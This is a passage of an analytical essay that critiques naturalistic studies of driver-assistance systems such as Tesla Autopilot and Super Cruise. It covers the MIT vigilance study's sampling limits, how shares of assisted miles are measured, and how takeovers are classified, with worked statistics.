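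The researchers measured what they called "functional vigilance", which combines the ability to detect critical signals with the ability to judge when and where to let the system drive. Edward Niedermeyer, a critic of the study, quotes this definition in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. A driver who keeps Autopilot off on a winding road also shows functional vigilance under this definition. But the annotations mostly measure detection, because Autopilot was already on at the start of every epoch.

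Rei gives this breakdown of the responses:

| Response to the tricky situation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory, before the situation developed | 90.6% | 7,870 |
| Rapid, in time | 4.5% | 390 |
| Slow or missed | 0% | 0 |
| Other | 4.9% | 425 |

The study's abstract gives the number of tricky situations as 8,729, while Rei gives it as 8,682. The abstract's figure is more reliable because the researchers wrote it, but the difference of 47 is too small to affect any conclusion. The "other" responses matter more. The researchers classed the driver as functionally vigilant in all cases, so they must have counted these responses as vigilant too. If even a few of them were slow, the 100% result would be wrong.

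Several people annotated each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the response was timely. This is a sensible way to settle hard cases, but it does not show how often the annotators differed at first, which kappa would measure.

### Why these drivers might have stayed alert

According to Rei's summary, the researchers suggested two explanations: drivers learn Autopilot's limits by using it, and tricky situations are common enough to stop them from trusting it too much.

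The second explanation is plausible because the drivers met a tricky situation about once every 13 Autopilot miles, or every 13 minutes at 60 mph. A driver whose help is needed that often has little time to become inattentive. A Slashdot commenter who claimed to be one of the drivers told Rei that they had learned Autopilot handled some situations badly, such as coming over the crest of a rise, and that these accounted for many of their disengagements.

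If drivers stayed alert because Autopilot often made mistakes, better automation could make them less alert. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation or later Autopilot hardware, and drivers covered most of the miles with older software. The result therefore applies to an early, error-prone system, and researchers would have to test it again on a more reliable one.

As The Drive acknowledges, the researchers cautioned that Tesla owners were unusually comfortable with technology, that the sample had no high-risk groups such as teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods than the study covered. They also raised doubts about how they had annotated tricky situations and measured functional vigilance, and about how far the concept applied to safety. MIT's page about the study, which a Tesla owners' forum quotes in *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on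 Autopilot*, refers only to a "relatively high degree of functional vigilance" among drivers in this data set.

### Lapses that leave no disengagement

The most serious problem is that the researchers looked for inattention only where Autopilot had disengaged, which usually means the driver did something. If a driver should have taken over and did not, Autopilot would normally stay on, and no annotator would see the episode. It might end harmlessly because another car moved away or Autopilot handled the situation at the last moment.

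Suppose drivers using Autopilot meet 9,000 tricky situations. They take over in time in 8,700 of them, and in the other 300 they are looking at a phone while Autopilot handles the situation without help. The drivers missed 3.3% of the situations, but a researcher who samples only disengagements will find 8,700 timely responses and no misses.

Annotators would still have seen any driver in the sample who took over late or failed to react after Autopilot switched itself off. They apparently found none, which is good evidence that when these drivers took over, they did so in time.

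Streetsblog's *Study drivers more reckless when their cars have more safe AV tech* (2020) describes a fatal crash in which the driver, Huang, never took over from Autopilot. He made no attempt to brake or steer at 75 mph. He had told his family that Autopilot behaved erratically at that spot, so he had learned about the system's limits but still crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American transport accidents, identified distraction as the main cause. Researchers would certainly notice a crash like this in their recordings. But if a driver was just as distracted when nothing was in the way, the recording would contain no disengagement for them to examine.

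The team could have found such lapses by searching the forward video for hazards, regardless of what the driver did. It could also have sampled random epochs of Autopilot driving, like the baselines in SHRP 2, although most would contain no tricky situation. Electrek reports that a later paper on drivers' glances in the MIT recordings found that attention fell with Autopilot on. Both results can be true, since a driver may look away more often and still take over in time.

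Another difficulty is that about nine in ten responses were anticipatory. The driver acted before the situation developed, so annotators had to judge what would have happened if the driver had not acted. A driver who takes over to leave the highway can look much like one who expects Autopilot to follow the wrong lane marking at the exit. Fridman raised a similar problem with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2019). Musk had said that Tesla treats all driver input as a sign of error, and Fridman asked how the company could tell an error from a driver's wish to take an exit. Musk answered that most such takeovers would disappear because a new feature would handle exits and lane changes.

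### How much a record of zero misses can prove

Even if the sample had included every tricky situation, zero misses would not mean that drivers never miss one. Another Slashdot commenter asked for confidence intervals, and a simple one is easy to calculate. If each of $n$ independent situations has the same probability $p$ of a miss, the chance of seeing no misses at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record:

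$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{8{,}729} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}900}$$

With one tricky situation every 13 miles, that limit corresponds to at most one miss in about 37,500 Autopilot miles, or about 27,000 misses in a billion miles.

The limit of 1 in 2,900 is also too optimistic, because the situations were not independent. USA Today's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* gives an interim count of 34 owners sharing 22 cars. If the final number was similar, each driver supplied an average of about 257 tricky situations. A careful driver is likely to be careful in most of them, so the last one adds much less information than one from a new driver.

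Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of situations per driver, and $\rho$ measures how alike one driver's situations are, from 0 (no more alike than situations from different drivers) to 1 (identical). Nobody has published $\rho$ for these data. If it were 0.05, a modest value, the 8,729 situations would be worth about 630 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate would rise to about 1 in 210. The correction is rough when there are no misses to analyse, but it shows that even a small $\rho$ makes the estimate much less precise.

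It is also useful to count drivers instead of situations. Suppose some owners are careless enough that a year of recording would reveal it. Finding none among 34 randomly chosen owners would still be compatible with about 8% of all owners being careless:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/34} \approx 0.084$$

That is a large group in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of cars, and it could account for much of the danger.

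The study is far too small to show anything directly about deaths. Musk told Fridman that almost 40,000 people a year died on American roads. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so there is roughly one death per 80 million miles, a distance about 700 times the Autopilot mileage in the study. The drivers had no crashes, but this would be unsurprising even if Autopilot doubled the risk of a fatal crash.

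Some coverage greatly overstated the study's size. Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* attributes the data to more than a billion miles driven by Tesla owners, about 3,000 times the real total.

### The dispute over the drivers and the researchers

In The Drive, Niedermeyer objected mainly to who took part in the study. MIT recruited owners partly through online forums such as Tesla Motors Club, whose culture he described as intensely pro-Tesla. He suspected that many participants owned Tesla stock and would drive carefully on camera to make Autopilot look good.

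This objection does apply to the Autopilot study, which recorded owners in their own cars. But Niedermeyer had no figures on how many participants held stock, and forums were only one source of volunteers. The Slashdot commenter who claimed to have taken part reported seeing a flyer at a Tesla service center and remembering the cameras only about 1% of the time. Keeping up a performance for a year of commuting would be hard. The milder objection, that people who agree to let researchers film them for a year are probably more careful than people who refuse, is more convincing.

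Niedermeyer also objected to MIT's background checks and training, which applied only to people who borrowed its cars. These are reasons for caution about results from the loaned cars, but they do not explain why Tesla owners did so well. Niedermeyer himself distinguished between borrowers and owners, but still listed the screening among his reasons to doubt that the project's data represent real Autopilot use.

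He also took the project's stated aim of understanding how driving with AI can be "safe and enjoyable" as a sign of bias. That is weak evidence, since a researcher can hope a system is safe and still count its failures honestly. Bias would matter most in the annotation, where people had to judge whether a response was timely.

The researchers thought that drivers became better supervisors by finding Autopilot's limits, sometimes by trying it outside the conditions it was designed for. Niedermeyer replied that the National Transportation Safety Board had identified the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot could operate as a factor in Josh Brown's earlier fatal crash. He also quoted Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. Musk's remark is only suggestive, because experienced users probably drive most of the Autopilot miles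 and would have most of the crashes even if experience made them safer.

The researchers released the study without peer review. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, suggested that Fridman submit it for review, and he blocked her on Twitter, according to Niedermeyer. The paper later disappeared from MIT's website. A reviewer would probably have asked about the missing confidence intervals and the decision to sample only disengagements, though neither the lack of review nor the paper's disappearance shows that the results are wrong.

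Niedermeyer was not neutral either. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too and that this had affected his view of the work. He did not give Fridman space to reply in the article, though he offered to publish a response. He co-hosts Autonocast, so its episode on the study is not independent criticism.

### What Musk made of the result

Musk quoted the abstract on Twitter, and Niedermeyer accused him of leaving out the caveats. Tesla then offered Fridman an interview. In his introduction, Fridman said that he had never spoken to Musk before, had never owned a Tesla or Tesla stock, and had received no research funding from the company. He also said that he had controlled the questions and cut nothing of substance. These statements address the suspicion of a financial interest, but not the sampling problem.

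During the interview, Fridman asked whether the results would hold for the wider population of drivers, and mentioned the criticism that a small minority might become less vigilant. Musk did not say whether the results would hold, but replied that vigilance would soon stop mattering because Autopilot was improving so fast. He predicted that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe. In September 2026, Tesla still required customers to supervise its most advanced system.

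Musk and Fridman also disagreed about using a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. Musk thought this made sense only while a system was no more reliable than a person. Fridman thought it would probably help in both the short and the long term, even though his study had found no lapses. According to *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot*, Fridman's MIT colleague Bryan Reimer considered Tesla's reasons for not using such monitoring seriously insufficient.

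## Why measured shares of assisted miles differ, 2018 to 2026

The Tesla owners in MIT's study had Autopilot on for 34.8% of their miles, and the people who borrowed cars from Russell and colleagues had steering and speed control on together for 32.5% of theirs. Other instrumented studies of partial automation report shares from 11% to almost half. Much of this spread comes from which miles the researchers counted and whom they recruited.

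Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, studied volunteers driving borrowed Range Rovers and Volvos, and separated their miles by type of road. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied 14 people who borrowed a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but works only on limited-access highways that have been mapped for it. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024) covers 47 cars that Virginia Tech had equipped with recorders, and extends the evidence from luxury cars to ordinary ones. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's 2020 project form, which has the same title, gives the project's dates as August 2019 to August 2021.

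| Study and system | Drivers | Car and training | Period | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, five models | 120 | Loaned, about 90 minutes | 2016–17 | Steering and speed control both on | All miles | 32.5% |
| USA Today, MIT's Tesla owners | 34 | Own, none | To May 2018 | Autopilot on | All miles | 36% (later 34.8%) |
| Reagan and colleagues (2019), Range Rover Evoque | 10 | Loaned, about 90 minutes | Four weeks each | ACC on | Freeway miles | 40% |
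| The same, Volvo S90 before an update | 10 | Loaned, about 90 minutes | 2016–17 | Pilot Assist on | Freeway miles | 11% |
| The same, Volvo S90 after the update | 10 | Loaned, about 90 minutes | 2017–18 | Pilot Assist on | Freeway miles | 20% |
| Reagan and colleagues (2024), Volvo S90 after a second update | 9 | Loaned, about 90 minutes | 2018–19 | Pilot Assist on | Freeway hours above 25 mph | 35% |
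| Gershon and colleagues, Super Cruise | 14 | Loaned, about 90 minutes | 2018–19 | Super Cruise on | Highway driving | Almost half |
| *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* | 47 cars | – | 2019–21 | Level 2 on | Time on trips with Level 2 use | 32% |

The first and last rows have nearly the same percentage but measure different things. In the 47 cars, Level 2 was on for 7.2 minutes of an average 22.8-minute trip, apparently counting only trips on which the driver used it. If those trips made up half of all driving time, Level 2 would have been on for 16% of the total, close to the 17% that Dunn and colleagues calculated for the borrowed luxury cars. The two figures of 32% therefore don't support the 47-car study's conclusion that use in ordinary cars will be comparable with earlier findings for luxury cars, though that conclusion may well be true.

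### Range Rover and Volvo drivers on different roads

The 2019 study was a joint project of MIT's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Volunteers drove one of two Evoques or two S90s, according to Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, which draws on the same trial. The Evoque had only ACC. The S90 had ACC and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, and drivers could choose either. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) gives these shares of miles:

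| Car | System | Freeways | Other main roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evoque | ACC | 40% | 7% |
| S90 before the update | ACC alone | 11% | – |
| S90 before the update | Pilot Assist | 11% | – |
| S90 after the update | ACC alone | 8% | – |
| S90 after the update | Pilot Assist | 20% | 11% |

The other main roads often have intersections, where these systems do not react to traffic lights, can miss stopped vehicles and may drift out of the lane. Many manuals advise against using the systems on such roads, but some say only that the system is for "highway use", which leaves the driver to decide what counts as a highway. The researchers therefore described use on these roads as potential misuse.

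A few drivers may account for much of the measured use. Some never used the systems, while one Evoque driver had ACC on for 41% of miles on these roads. If the ten Evoque drivers in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* all drove the same distance, that one person would supply about four of the seven percentage points. One S90 driver used Pilot Assist for 30% of such miles after the update, which on the same assumption is three of the 11 points.

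The Evoque drivers also used assistance more than the S90 drivers did, although their car offered less of it. On freeways, the S90 drivers had either system on for 22% of miles before the update and 28% after it, compared with 40% in the Evoque. The Evoque's ACC may have been more pleasant to use, or its ten drivers may have liked cruise control, but the study's data can't separate these explanations.

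### Whether the Volvo update caused the rise

Pilot Assist's share of freeway miles nearly doubled after the June 2017 update. Some of the added miles replaced miles driven with ACC, since the share of miles with either system on rose by only six percentage points.

The new software could plausibly have affected use because it kept steering in more places. It could have raised the share even if drivers behaved exactly as before, because miles on which steering would previously have been temporarily inactive would now count as assisted. Any such increase was probably small. Even if all the inactive time that Reagan and colleagues removed in their 2024 paper came from the first group, it would be only about 3% of that group's driving.

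The bigger problem is that different people drove the cars before and after the software changed. Ten people had them from November 2016 to June 2017, and another ten from June 2017 to March 2018. Any difference between the two groups' commutes or interest in technology would look like an effect of the software.

The 2024 analysis also found a much smaller rise. It measured hours instead of miles, and excluded speeds below 25 mph and video too dark to annotate. The hours work out as follows:

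| Group | Pilot Assist | ACC alone | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates | 7% | 9% | 17% |
| Between the updates | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| After both updates | 35% | 21% | 56% |

In the researchers' model, the first group's odds of using either system were 1.06 times the second group's (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.28). They concluded that the first update had little influence on how much people used automation. That seems right for assistance as a whole, though drivers may still have shifted somewhat from ACC to Pilot Assist.

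Use of assistance was much higher in the third group, whose training and recruitment had also changed, but the size of the difference depends on how it is calculated. In the pooled hours, the first group's odds of using assistance were about 0.16 times the third group's. In the researchers' model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same person, the ratio was 0.76. The most likely explanation is that a few people in the third group drove long hours with assistance on. They would dominate the pooled hours but have less influence on the model's estimate.

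### Road mix and availability

The kinds of road people drive on can change the overall share a great deal, even if their habits on each kind of road stay the same. If a driver covers a fraction $w_r$ of all miles on road type $r$, and uses assistance for a share $s_r$ of those miles, then

$$\text{overall share} = \sum_r w_r\,s_r$$

Suppose two people use ACC exactly as the Evoque drivers did, on 40% of freeway miles and 7% of other miles. One drives 80% of her miles on freeways and the other 30%:

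$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 7\% \approx 33\% \qquad\qquad 0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 7\% \approx 17\%$$

The first person's share is twice as high, although both make the same choices on the same roads.

Most people who borrowed cars in these studies were highway commuters, but limited-access roads carry only about a third of all US miles, as Reagan and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. With that mix of roads, the Evoque rates would give an overall share of about 18%, and probably less, because people are unlikely to use ACC as much on small streets as on main roads.

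Road mix also makes it hard to compare Super Cruise with Autopilot. The 14 Cadillac drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, about half of an implied total of a little over 11,000 highway miles. If highways made up 65% of their driving, they used Super Cruise for about a third of all miles, similar to the Tesla owners' share with Autopilot.

A system that works in more places will also usually have a higher share of all miles, even if drivers like it no better. Super Cruise cannot add any miles on ordinary streets because it will not switch on there. Autopilot could be used there, and drivers did use it at lower speeds. USA Today reports that 25 to 45 mph was the second most common speed range for its use, after highway speeds.

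Quality should matter too, since people have less reason to keep using a system that often drops out or brakes awkwardly. These studies give little direct evidence of this, because the drivers differed whenever the systems did. In the clearest comparison, between the Evoque and the S90, the car with the simpler system had the higher share of assisted miles.

### Ownership, instructions and time

Owners do not consistently use assistance more than borrowers do, even though they chose their cars and may have paid extra for it. Tesla owners' share was only about two percentage points higher than that of Russell and colleagues' borrowers, and German owners in euroFOT used ACC less on motorways than Michigan borrowers had on interstates. Loan conditions may hide an effect of ownership. Gershon and colleagues, for example, required participants to have a highway commute and paid their tolls, which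 removed one reason to take a slower road where Super Cruise would not work.

How much people use a system also depends partly on whether they are told to use it. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, people advised to engage the system on the interstate whenever they thought it safe did so more than 70% of the time. Training can act as a weaker instruction, because a researcher who demonstrates the benefits of Pilot Assist before participants take the car is suggesting that they should use it.

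The length of a study matters because use changes over time, and not always in the same direction. In all three Volvo groups, people used assistance for a smaller part of their driving in the last two weeks than in the first two:

| Volvo group | Weeks 1 and 2 | Weeks 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before both updates | 20% | 12% |
| Between the updates | 20% | 13% |
| After both updates | 62% | 48% |

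After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the odds of using assistance were 10% lower in the second half. The change is statistically significant but much smaller than the pooled hours suggest, so heavy drivers may again account for much of the fall. Use stayed almost level over four weeks in Michigan and rose over many months in euroFOT. Novelty may raise use at first and habit may raise it later, in which case a four-week loan would mostly measure the effect of novelty. Testing this would require recording the same owners from the week they bought the car, which none of the studies in the table did.

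### Differences between people

USA Today reported that most Tesla owners used Autopilot regularly, but some who loved their cars never engaged it. Use also varied widely among the 14 first-time users in Mueller and colleagues' study, who drove an average of 653 miles with Autopilot in a month, with a standard deviation of 517 miles. These figures are rough, because the study's total of 12,161 Autopilot miles works out at 869 per driver. Some of the variation also reflects how far each person drove, and the Autopilot miles can't be converted into shares without the total mileage.

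For *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, Antin, Klauer and colleagues lent Level 2 cars to people in their seventies for six weeks. None used the systems for more than three hours, whereas Russell and colleagues' younger participants averaged almost ten hours in four weeks.

The older and younger groups differed in location as well as age, so age may not explain why the older group used assistance less. The older drivers lived in and around Blacksburg, a largely suburban and rural part of Virginia, while the younger ones commuted around Washington. In Michigan, people in their sixties had been the heaviest users of ACC. The older drivers in Virginia may have made fewer trips on which the assistance was worth switching on.

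### How many drivers a reliable average needs

When people differ this much, the average from a small group depends heavily on who happened to join. For $n$ drivers whose individual shares have a standard deviation $s$, the 95% margin of error on the average driver's share is roughly

$$\text{margin} = t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is about 2 for large groups and slightly higher for small ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 percentage points. That is an assumption, but a reasonable one: if drivers' shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would be 29 points, and if half the drivers never used the system and the other half always did, it would be 50. For 14 drivers,

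$$2.16 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

If the Cadillac drivers' individual shares averaged 48%, the average among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%. The margin shrinks slowly as the group grows:

| Drivers | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±18 points |
| 14 | ±14 points |
| 25 | ±10 points |
| 50 | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±5 points |

The euroFOT planners found that adding drivers improves an estimate more than recording the same drivers for longer. But adding drivers does not correct for biased recruitment, so a study of a hundred highway commuters gives a precise estimate only for highway commuters.

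By this calculation, the margin of error is about ±9 points for the 34 Tesla owners and between ±4 and ±5 points for Russell and colleagues' 120 borrowers. The closeness of 34.8% and 32.5% could easily be due to chance.

Comparing two groups is harder still, because both averages are uncertain. With ten Volvo drivers before the update, ten after it and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin on the difference is about ±23 points, far more than the nine-point rise in Pilot Assist use. Even if the standard deviation were only ten points, the margin would be about ±9. At 25 points, researchers would need about 60 drivers in each group to reduce the margin to ±9.

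Recording the same people before and after an update is much more efficient, because it cancels out stable differences between them. If the correlation between drivers' shares in the two periods were 0.8, individual changes would have a standard deviation of about 16 points:

$$25 \times \sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.8)} \approx 16$$

About 15 drivers would then give the same nine-point margin. The season or the drivers' experience could still change between the two periods, so researchers would ideally also follow some drivers who did not get the update.

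### Systems that also work on city streets

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is partial automation that also works on city streets, so its share of miles is hard to compare with those of older systems. If a third of a driver's miles are on freeways, a freeway-only system can assist with at most 33% of the total. If the driver uses it for half of those freeway miles, its share is about 17%. If the same driver switches to a system that works everywhere and again uses it for half of the eligible miles, the share rises to 50%.

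According to Tesla figures reported by EVWire (2026), 36% of the distance driven with Full Self-Driving in Europe from April to July 2026 was on roads other than highways. This percentage doesn't measure how much of their total driving owners handed over to the system.

Independent recordings that include city driving are becoming available, but the largest recent collection cannot be used to calculate the share of miles driven with assistance. Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The cars ran software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can either control a car or just record while the factory system does. Each clip covers only the 20 seconds around a disengagement, so it does not show whether assistance had been on for two minutes or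 two hours. Many of the drives came from the openpilot community, whose members probably care more about driver assistance than most owners do.

The newer NHTSA study that Fincannon and Weaver describe is much better suited to measuring use. It aims to record 144 drivers, including 24 owners of a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving, in and around Washington, Denver and Seattle. Each is to be recorded continuously for at least six months, and some for 18. Participants drive their own cars as they normally would and are offered up to $1,100 for the first six months, according to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's recruitment page, *Daisy Research Study*.

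Fincannon and Weaver say that requirements about Level 2 use might make recruitment difficult. If the team turns away owners who never use the systems, its averages will describe users instead of all owners. If drivers' shares have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the full sample would give the average share to within about 4 points. The average for the 24 Tesla drivers would be accurate only to within about 11 points, and the averages for two models would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

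## Who ends the assistance, and how drivers take over

Two drivers with the same share of assisted miles can take back control in very different ways. One may switch the system off before each exit, while the other waits until it shuts off in a curve. Both events are disengagements, so a total count doesn't separate careful supervision from system failure. Mueller and colleagues use the term "driver disengagement" differently, to mean distraction, drowsiness and inattention.

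### Four questions about each event

To separate these events, a researcher can ask who started the disengagement, why, how urgent it was, and what assistance remained.

| Question | Possible answers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | Driver, system or unclear | Order of pedal, steering and button signals, alerts and changes in system state |
| Why? | Leaving the highway, a manoeuvre, dislike of how the car was driving, a system limit or fault, an inattentive driver, a slip of the hand | Road video, location, sometimes the driver's own account |
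| How urgent was it? | Planned, precautionary or immediate | Gap and closing speed to the car ahead, force of braking or steering |
| What remained? | ACC, steering alone or manual driving | System state afterwards |

A driver who presses the cancel button half a minute before an exit is making a planned disengagement and returns to fully manual driving. The system can also start a disengagement when it reaches its limits, as when it stops steering at the edge of a construction zone but adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps controlling speed.

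Researchers usually begin with data from the CAN bus. For *BATON*, a collection of recordings from 173 drivers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) read one flag for steering assistance and another for speed control. Drivers had exactly one kind of assistance on for 16.3% of driving time. In their main analysis, the researchers counted driving as assisted if either flag was on. A drop from partial automation to ACC therefore does not count as a takeover in that analysis, though it is a disengagement in the sense used here.

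The recorded on/off status of a system can also flip briefly in error, so researchers set minimum durations. Yang and colleagues required at least ten seconds of assistance followed by ten seconds of manual driving. This removes spurious events, but also some real ones, such as when a driver steers around a pothole and switches the system back on five seconds later.

Annotators then watch the video to see the circumstances of each disengagement. For their Super Cruise study, Gershon and colleagues filtered the CAN data for possible system-initiated disengagements. Experienced coders watched the ten seconds of video before and after each one to confirm it and describe the road.

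### Events that are hard to assign

A takeover that the driver started can be misclassified as system-initiated if an analyst looks only at the alert and the assistance flag. Suppose a driver sees traffic slowing and brakes, and a third of a second later the car sounds an alert and the flag changes to off. The driver acted first, and the alert may only indicate that braking had cancelled the assistance.

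Wang and Zhou record both the driver's first braking or steering and the logged disengagement. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver's input came before the disengagement. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, or two to three frames of MIT's video, so annotators could hardly see which came first. The order also depends on how much input each car requires before it ends the assistance. A reasonable rule is to classify the event as driver-initiated if the driver's input came before any alert, and to record the alert separately.

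A driver who ends the assistance by changing lanes may not be objecting to anything the system did. In the Leeds simulator experiment, *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers could end partial automation with a button, a pedal or a turn of the wheel of more than two degrees. Most used the wheel, which they had to turn anyway to change lanes. If the car resumes steering by itself in the new lane, whether the event counts as a disengagement depends on the minimum duration the researcher has chosen.

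Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers that led into a lane change, a turn or a stop at a light or sign, along with events they could not interpret. That left 6,206 of their 16,446 clips, so an analysis of all the clips would mostly describe planned manoeuvres and unclear cases.

Drivers can also switch the assistance off by accident when they turn the wheel. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, some of whom had done this while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel. The signals in such cases look like a decision to take over, although the driver wanted the assistance to continue.

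The last difficult case is a system that shuts off because the driver did not respond to reminders. The Tesla Model 3s in Mueller and colleagues' study first displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip. The 14 drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 Autopilot miles, or about one every three miles. Only 16 reminders ended in a lockout, and 12 of those involved the same driver.

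The system initiates a lockout in response to the driver's behaviour, so a lockout shouldn't count as the system failing to handle the road. It also doesn't prove that the driver had let go of the wheel, because the sensor measured turning force rather than touch. Annotators could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockout sequences, and in eight of those a hand was already on the wheel when the first reminder appeared.

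### Transfers of control with Super Cruise

In 2021 Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT published *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving*, a study of how control passed between drivers and Cadillac's Super Cruise. Drives averaged 9.98 transfers of control. Gershon had instead expected people to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway, according to *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021). If the average includes transfers in both directions, as the term suggests, roughly half of them returned control to the driver.

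Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, describe how the MIT team studied the reasons. Annotators examined 428 complete disengagements from 14 drivers, some started by the driver and some by the system. They sorted the driver-initiated ones into three levels:

- strategic, which concerns the trip as a whole, such as leaving the highway;
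- manoeuvre, such as overtaking;
- control, which concerns immediate steering and speed.

Dalgaard concludes that drivers took over because they preferred to drive, not because they were reacting to danger. It is plausible that they weren't reacting to danger, since a commute is unlikely to include ten emergencies. The claim about preference goes too far, because a driver who takes over for an exit may only be following the route home, and the annotators had no statements from the drivers about their reasons.

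In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023), Gershon, Mehler and Reimer examined times when Super Cruise disengaged on its own. They found 265 in 5,514 miles with the system on, or about one every 21 miles (19 minutes at 65 mph). The 14 drivers each had between 0 and 52, so the average describes few of them well.

The causes of the disengagements included changes in the road, system faults and driver behaviour, such as accelerating beyond the point where ACC could brake adequately. Most happened on dry roads (91%) and in daylight (75%), but people probably did most of their Super Cruise driving in those conditions, so these figures don't show whether rain or darkness made disengagements more likely.

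The detailed analysis was limited to the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89% of these the car fell back to ACC, and in the other 11% it went straight to manual driving. If "complete" in the 2021 paper means ending in manual driving, its 428 disengagements left out most of the times Super Cruise stopped steering.

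Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 78% of the time in the ten seconds before the system's request to take over. The researchers then looked for the points at which behaviour changed:

| Time after the request | Change across all events |
|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | Glances to the road begin to fall |
| 0.6 seconds | Drivers begin to put their hands on the wheel |
| 1.5 seconds | The proportion with a hand on the wheel levels off |
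| 6.1 seconds | Glances to the road begin to recover |

Drivers' hands therefore settled well before their eyes did. The share of glances at the road fell from 80% before the request to 69% after it, while the share at the instrument cluster rose from 6% to 24%. Changes of glance location rose from 845 in the ten seconds before the requests to 1,218 in the ten seconds after. Glances away from the road did not become significantly longer.

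Gershon and colleagues suggest that drivers were checking why the system had stopped or what was still on. That makes sense because ACC usually stays on, so the driver has to find out whether to control the pedals as well as the wheel. A clearer display might shorten this check. Recovery only began at 6.1 seconds, when drivers were still looking at the road less than before the request. The 15-second figure from L3Pilot's Gothenburg study is the time to full recovery.

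Takeover took 2.4 seconds on average when the driver's hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds when at least one hand was on it. At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 metres per second, so the difference corresponds to

$$0.6 \times 29 \approx 17 \text{ metres}$$

Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, so the car was still under control over those 17 metres. Takeover time in this study ends when the driver actively steers, so the averages are not comparable with Russell and colleagues' times for a hand to return to the wheel. The drivers also chose when to hold the wheel, and may have done so where they expected trouble. If so, they were faster partly because they were ready to take over, and not only because their hands were already on the wheel.

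### The seconds after a takeover

Takeover time shows when the driver resumed control, but not when a dangerous situation ended. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They found 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance ended. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after assistance ended was below the lowest in the five seconds before.

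The driver needn't have done anything wrong for this to happen. If the gap is $s$, the closing speed is $c$, and the driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by $b$, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(\text{time to collision})}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Time to collision starts to rise only when $b$, the rate at which the closing speed falls, exceeds $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the driver has to reduce the closing speed by more than 0.83 metres per second every second. At twice the closing speed and the same gap, the driver has to reduce it four times as fast.

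In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, so a fast takeover is not necessarily a safe one. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about three-quarters of the 2,031 closing cases, the car stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level within five seconds. These figures do not show that taking over made driving more dangerous, because a shrinking gap is a good reason to take over.

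### Reasons from sensors and from drivers

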